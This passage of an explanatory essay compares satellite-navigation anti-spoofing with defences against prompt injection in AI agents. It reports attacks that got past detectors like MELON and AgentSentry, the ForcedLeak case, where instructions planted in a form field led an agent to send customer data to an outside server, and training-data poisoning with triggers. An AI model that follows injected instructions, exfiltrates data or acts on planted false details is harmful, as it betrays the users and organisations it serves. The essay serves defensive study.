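- IntentGuard finds that the only instruction, to pay the bill, came from the user.

AgentSentry also has this weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested it with attacks designed to get around it. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, AgentSentry stopped 17. The other two supplied false details of a recipient as if they were ordinary facts. AgentSentry checks whether an action depends on planted instructions, not whether a plausible detail is true.

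The user's request can reveal a false detail only if it specifies the correct one. If the user had typed the account number, PlanGuard's second stage could have detected that the agent was about to use a different one. In Gong and Deng's example, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and an injection redirects the agent to a system folder. The mismatch is visible because the request names the right folder. But people use agents partly to avoid looking up such details.

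These methods can also miss attacks that change what the agent tells the user. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had got past MELON and found that 73% needed no tool call. Some tried to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. IntentGuard might catch such an attack if it contained an instruction to the agent, but not if it consisted only of a false claim about the product.

### Results against adaptive attackers

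The results in the table come from attacks that did not adjust to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who had plenty of computing power and adapted their attacks to the defence. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

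MELON, one of the twelve, had an average attack success rate of 1.3% with Llama 3.3 70B in its designers' tests. With the same model, Nasr and colleagues reached 76% using an automated attack given no information about how MELON works, and 95% when the attacker knew its design. Participants in a public competition also found 69 attacks that worked against it.

This fits with a weakness in MELON's design. Its second run leaves out the user's request but still includes the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence both runs. They are therefore not independent by the standard used for navigation receivers. PlanGuard's plan doesn't have this weakness, so an adaptive attacker would have to find a harmful action that the plan allows or mislead the model in the second stage.

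Nasr and colleagues did not test the other methods in this section, so the available figures come from the methods' designers. Kang and colleagues' strongest adaptive attack succeeded 72–100% of the time without a defence and 8.5–10.9% against IntentGuard. Wang and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at parts of ActGuard, and neither increased the attackers' success. MELON's designers had also reported good results before Nasr and colleagues tested it, so a determined outsider might do considerably better against these defences too.

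Developers also train models to resist injections by themselves. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured how well this training works against 16 cooperating AI agents. The agents had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios, and a model counted as resisting a scenario only if every try failed.

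| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | Scenarios resisted after all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

At least one injection succeeded against even the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, in about a third of the scenarios. The share of all injections that succeed could be far lower, since a success rate of about 0.13% per try would be enough to produce that result if every try had the same chance. But an attacker can practise on a copy of the model before planting anything, and an injection on a page that thousands of agents visit needs to work on only a few of them.

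The attacker's ability also mattered. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries when weaker Gemini models controlled the attacking agents, but only 87% of scenarios when the attackers were also Gemini 4 Argon. Better models may therefore strengthen both attacks and resistance.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models, so these results don't show how well a model would perform with a separate check on its actions. The attacker's goal in every scenario was a harmless tool call from a field unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutoring session. A planner given only the user's request would have been unlikely to list that call, so PlanGuard's first stage could have blocked many of these calls even after the model had followed the injection.

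## Which parts of the navigation method carry over to agents, and what fills the gaps?

A receiver's consistency checks depend on five features of satellite navigation. An agent has most of these only in part and lacks one entirely, so it also needs defences that don't depend on recognising an attack. In navigation, one such defence is to use signals that carry proof of their origin.

| What the checks rely on | Receiver | Agent |
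|---|---|---|
| A known distribution of normal error | Yes | In part, for numbers it has seen many times |
| A physical law that predicts the next reading | Yes | No |
| An independent sensor | Yes, unless satellite fixes correct it | In part, for some facts |
| Harm that grows with deviation | Yes | In part, for amounts but not for identities |
| A safe fallback after an alarm | For a limited time | Yes, until it does something irreversible |

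### The five assumptions compared

An agent has no history to compare against for most of what it reads, but one that pays the same electricity company every month can estimate how much the bill normally varies. Suppose past bills averaged £80, with a standard deviation of £10, and a new one is for £130. The normalised square, which is the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation and then squared, is 25. This is well above the 1% threshold of 6.63, but that threshold assumes a bell curve, and bills may not follow one, for example in a cold January. The 1% threshold that holds for any distribution is 100, which only a bill above £180 would exceed.

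The largest gap is that agents have no physical law to check their inputs against. In *Inertial Reference Systems*, an article for the manufacturer Honeywell, Hammack describes what one pilot saw during a spoofing attack. The GPS position was suddenly more than 100 nautical miles from the flight computer's position. The GPS also gave a ground speed of 27 knots and an altitude of 3,607 feet, while the aircraft was cruising at about 41,000 feet. No airliner can move like that, so the readings had to be false.

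Text has no equivalent constraint. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) that "semantic observations have no physics". For example, an honest airline can double a fare or cancel a route overnight. Some documents do follow arithmetic rules, such as a bank statement, whose closing balance should equal the opening balance plus money paid in minus money paid out. But an attacker who writes the whole statement can make the sums correct.

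An inertial unit measures the same motion that the satellites report, so it can check every fix. An agent also has independent sources, but each covers only certain facts. The user's request can expose an unrelated action, and a staff directory can expose a false sender, but neither can confirm a fare to Lisbon. Limits on how far a value may deviate also help only with some facts, reducing the harm from a false price but not from a false account number.

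An agent is better off than an aircraft after an alarm, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. According to Hammack, the crew can switch off the satellite input and use inertial navigation, which typically drifts by one or two miles an hour, or radio beacons on the ground. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, which combines positions from satellites and cameras. The monitor blocks the satellite position if its estimated error is too large for the width of the road, and blocks the camera position if, for example, an image freezes. If both fail, the monitor can only send the car's controller a critical alarm. An agent that hasn't yet paid for a flight can wait and ask the user.

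### Useful information is surprising

The lack of a physical law matters so much because an agent opens a page to find an answer it doesn't know. A useful page therefore contains something the agent didn't expect, whereas a genuine satellite fix usually makes only a small correction to the position a receiver has already estimated with its inertial unit.

A standard measure of surprise makes this precise:

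surprise in bits = log₂(1 / probability the agent gave to the content)

Content with a probability of 1 in 2 carries 1 bit of surprise. A probability of 1 in 20 gives 4.3 bits, and 1 in 100 gives 6.6 bits.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 honest booking pages, and 400 of them contain something true that it had given a chance of 1 in 100 or less, such as an unusual fare or a changed timetable. An attacker's page falsely promises a refund, which the agent had given a 1 in 20 chance. To flag the false promise, the test needs a threshold below 4.3 bits, but it will then also flag those 400 honest pages, a false-alarm rate of at least 40%.

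A test based on surprise alone can't catch a lie without also flagging every honest page that contains something more surprising. The attacker can choose a lie that the agent will find quite likely.

A strict test also limits what the agent can learn. Suppose the agent thinks the fare is equally likely to be any whole number of pounds from £60 to £159. Each fare then has a probability of 1 in 100, so a test with a threshold of 4.3 bits would reject them all, including the true fare.

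This argument doesn't apply to tests that use other information, such as a second source or a model of what attackers write. An agent is also more uncertain about some parts of a page than others. An unfamiliar amount on an electricity bill isn't suspicious, because the agent opened the bill to learn the amount due, but an instruction to forward the user's inbox is suspicious. The defences that start from the user's task rely on this difference.

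### When the knowledge used for checking is corrupted

A sensor used as an independent check can stop being independent. In September 2023, airliners over Iraq began to pick up false GPS signals. In most of the 12 early reports behind OPSGROUP's *Flights misled over position, navigation failure follows*, the inertial reference system also became unusable, and crews had to ask air traffic controllers for directions. In Honeywell Aerospace's *Inertial Reference Systems and GPS Spoofing*, a Honeywell executive replied that spoofing does not affect inertial data in flight.

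Both accounts can be right, because many newer aircraft have a hybrid system that uses satellite fixes to correct inertial drift. Hammack explains that false fixes corrupt the hybrid position immediately in older models and eventually in newer ones. The system also calculates a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect, so the aircraft still had an independent check. However, the flight computer often used the corrupted hybrid position.

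A 2024 report by a working group on GPS spoofing, available from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, explains how the error spreads. Newer flight computers use the position source that appears most accurate, usually the hybrid system if the aircraft has one. The computer also stores the locations of ground radio beacons and rejects any that seem too far away. Once it has accepted a false position, it can reject the genuine beacons that would have corrected the error.

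Corruption can also outlast the attack. A receiver keeps each satellite's orbit data in memory until the data expire. A spoofer can send false orbits, dated in the future, for satellites that are still below the horizon. The receiver seems to recover when the aircraft leaves the area. Hours later those satellites rise, and the receiver combines their genuine signals with the stored false orbits, because the false data appear newer. Traditional RAIM protects against only one faulty satellite, but most of the satellites in view may eventually be affected.

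The working group thinks this may have happened to United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The flight encountered spoofing early on, and its recorded track was erratic for the rest of the journey. The receiver needs a "cold" restart to erase the stored orbits, because an ordinary restart keeps them.

Text planted in an agent's records can lie dormant in the same way. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that security researchers at Noma disclosed in September 2025. The researchers put instructions in the description field of an ordinary web form, and the text stayed in the company's customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that entry. The agent answered the employee's question and also sent customer data to an outside server. An agent that treated everything in the company's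 database as trusted prior knowledge would have had no reason to check the planted text.

Erasing an agent's memory is equivalent to a cold restart, but Schneier and Raghavan point out that it also erases the context the agent needs. Summarising the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because the summary may include the injection. If an agent recorded where each memory came from, it could delete only those derived from a suspect page.

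Training data are harder to repair. Schneier and Raghavan describe an attacker who plants coded instructions on web pages, waits for a developer to train a model on them, and activates them years later with a trigger phrase. They present this as a risk and report no experiment. Sutradhar and Roger showed that training on documents that treat false facts as true can make a model accept those facts without comment. But they controlled all of the extra training, while someone who publishes a few web pages controls only a tiny part of a model's training data. If such an attack worked, the agent could not detect it by consulting its own knowledge, and removing it might require retraining.

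### Proving where a signal came from

Consistency checks fail when an attacker forges all the inputs so that they agree. Satellite operators can make this harder by authenticating their signals. Europe's Galileo system has done so since 24 July 2025 with a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Galileo authenticates its navigation data. Galileo broadcasts the data, then in the next 30-second block broadcasts a short tag calculated from the data with a secret key. It usually reveals the key in the block after that. The receiver uses the key to recalculate the tag and checks that it matches the one broadcast. A forger can't produce a valid tag before Galileo reveals the key, and by then the key is out of date.

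The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. Galileo generates a long chain of keys, calculating each from the one before with a function that nobody can practically reverse, and reveals them in the opposite order. Anyone can trace a revealed key to the last key generated, which carries Galileo's digital signature, but can't work out the keys still to be revealed.

Manufacturers already use OSNMA. Every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). However, the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless a certified system supplements it. The document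 also states that OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal but not the range.

Replay attacks are still possible because the tag doesn't cover the signal's arrival time. An attacker can rebroadcast a genuine message with altered timing, and the receiver will compute a false position from authentic data.

A receiver can reject old recordings by comparing the time in the signal with its own clock, usually allowing a difference of about 30 seconds. But some receivers set that clock from an internet time server without verifying the reply. Wang and colleagues set the receiver's clock back to match an old signal. They then replayed recorded signals and forged new ones for locations they chose, using keys that Galileo had already revealed. Both methods worked on two commercial receivers and two software-based ones, because the attackers controlled the signal and the clock used to check it.

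Galileo's next step is to authenticate the range as well. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts part of the signal used for ranging. The receiver records a few milliseconds of this encrypted signal. It can later unlock a reference copy that it downloaded in advance and check that the two match. Until then, the receiver has to decide whether to use the position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that tests with satellites sending encrypted signals began on 3 December 2025. The service was still in development in August 2026.

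Digital signatures can likewise show an agent who published a document and that nobody has altered it since. They can't show that the document is true, and an attacker can resend an old one. A genuine invoice from last year still has a valid signature, so an agent that doesn't check its date or the payment records might pay it twice. A trusted web address can also get a new owner. In ForcedLeak, the data went to a server at an address on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. According to O'Reilly, the address had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars.

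### Labels that limit what a web page can influence

An agent can also use a text's origin to decide what the text may affect, an approach called information-flow control. The software labels each input as trusted or untrusted and passes the label on to everything derived from that input. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted material counts as untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026), which builds these controls into a command line for agents, gives the basic rule that a model's decision to take a consequential action may rest only on trusted inputs.

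Applied crudely, this rule would stop an agent from doing much after it opened its first web page, because that page could influence everything the model wrote afterward. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft to avoid this. FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a second, isolated model that has no tools a question about the text.

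The software can restrict the isolated model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. An injected command can't fit into a yes or a no, so a developer may decide to let the agent act on the answer. But the answer can still be false. If a dishonest seller gets the model to answer yes when asked whether the £95 fare is refundable, the agent may buy a ticket that can't be refunded.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Practical attacks succeeded when the researchers turned off the policy checks, so this result doesn't show that FIDES was good at recognising injections. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

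In CaMeL, a similar but stricter system, a plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas an agent in FIDES may read the hidden text if it accepts limits on its later actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* and report that defences of this type, including both systems, have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the comparison with unprotected agents unfair, because in real use those agents would normally ask a person to approve consequential actions, and the benchmark doesn't count those interruptions.

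Labels can stop the payment to the wrong account, which the task-based defences would probably miss. The account number comes from an emailed bill, so it is untrusted, and the strict policy blocks any payment that uses it. But the policy also blocks payments to the genuine account, because the label depends only on where the number came from. To pay any bill without asking the user, the agent needs a trusted source for the number, such as a list of payees the user has approved.

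Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce the number of questions to the user with an agent called Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning its actions. It can also ask the user to approve a whole document instead of individual actions. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, the user then answers one question instead of ten. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

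The researchers measured this without attacks and assumed the user would approve every necessary action. They didn't test whether users would notice a planted item on the list. If the user approves the email without reading it closely, the software relabels the injection as trusted along with everything else.

Labels also do little to stop lies that affect only what the user believes. Costa and colleagues check tool calls but treat the agent's reply to the user as inconsequential by default, so the reply can still contain a false claim about a product. Developers could apply a policy to replies too, but an agent that never reported anything from an untrusted page could not do research.

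### Fixed limits on actions

A simpler safeguard is to check each action against rules that no text can change. O'Reilly gives the example of an agent that approves invoices. Ordinary code, not a language model, rejects any invoice above $50,000 or from a supplier that isn't on an approved list, and sends anything above $10,000 to a person. If an injection causes the agent to approve $1.2 million, the code blocks the payment regardless of why the agent approved it. The same injection could also manipulate a second language model used in place of the code.

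The code can only check actions that arrive in a fixed format, such as a payment with separate fields for the supplier and the amount. If an email asks the agent to pay a supplier's outstanding balance, a model may have to work out the amount, but the code should check that amount against the company's own accounts, not the email.

For agents, harm doesn't grow with the size of the deviation, but fixed limits partly make up for this. Caps of £200 per payment and £500 per day limit the loss even if the account number is false. For the electricity bill, the user could combine a cap with labels, requiring the account number to come from the approved list but accepting an amount of up to £200 from the bill. An attacker who altered the bill could then cause an overpayment to the electricity company, but couldn't redirect the money.

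The £95 flight would still pass a £200 cap. Requiring an approved payee would stop it, but would also block every purchase from a new seller. Some decisions, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, can't be reduced to a rule. For these, O'Reilly recommends making actions reversible and having a person review any with serious consequences.

### Should designers give up on detection?

Schneier and Raghavan argue that integrity is "an architecture you choose" and can't be added to a finished system. They describe an agent as repeatedly observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and say an attacker can interfere at every stage. Like David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, they see no built-in way for a language model to separate instructions from data. Attackers can copy special markers that developers add for this purpose, claim a higher rank if developers rank instructions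 by authority, and attack a second model used as a guard. They conclude that an agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security.

Their argument is strongest against defences inside the model, and the success of adaptive attacks supports it. It is weaker against a system such as FIDES, which is built to enforce its policies in ordinary software even if the model is fooled. The drawback is the lost tasks and extra approvals that Kolluri and colleagues measured. A system designed for integrity can also use cross-checks. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, August 2025) recommends a variety of input channels for cross-checking, along with authenticated sources and signed sensor data.

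Experience in aviation suggests that imperfect detection is still useful. According to OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), nearly all the spoofing that affected airliners came from military units near conflict zones, often trying to disrupt drones, and there was no evidence that they were deliberately targeting airliners. The signals were not carefully matched to any one aircraft, so they often left obvious signs, many of which a careful spoofer could have avoided. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists several signs that the US regulator tells pilots to look for, including time shifts, conflicting positions and false terrain warnings.

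The same may be true of agents. Suppose 95 of every 100 injections are copied from published examples, and the other five come from attackers who have adapted to the detector. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on AgentDojo in Liu's tests, caught 82% of that benchmark's fixed attacks. If it did as well on the copied injections and missed all the adapted ones, it would catch about 78 of the 100. Nobody has measured the real proportions. O'Reilly makes a similar case for keeping input filters while relying on fixed rules to contain the attacks they miss.

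The advantage may not last, because attackers can share better methods as easily as crude ones. OPSGROUP expects that receivers using several satellite systems and frequencies will protect against spoofing only briefly, until spoofers "change some settings in their menus". An attacker who finds an injection that gets past a popular detector can publish it for others to copy.
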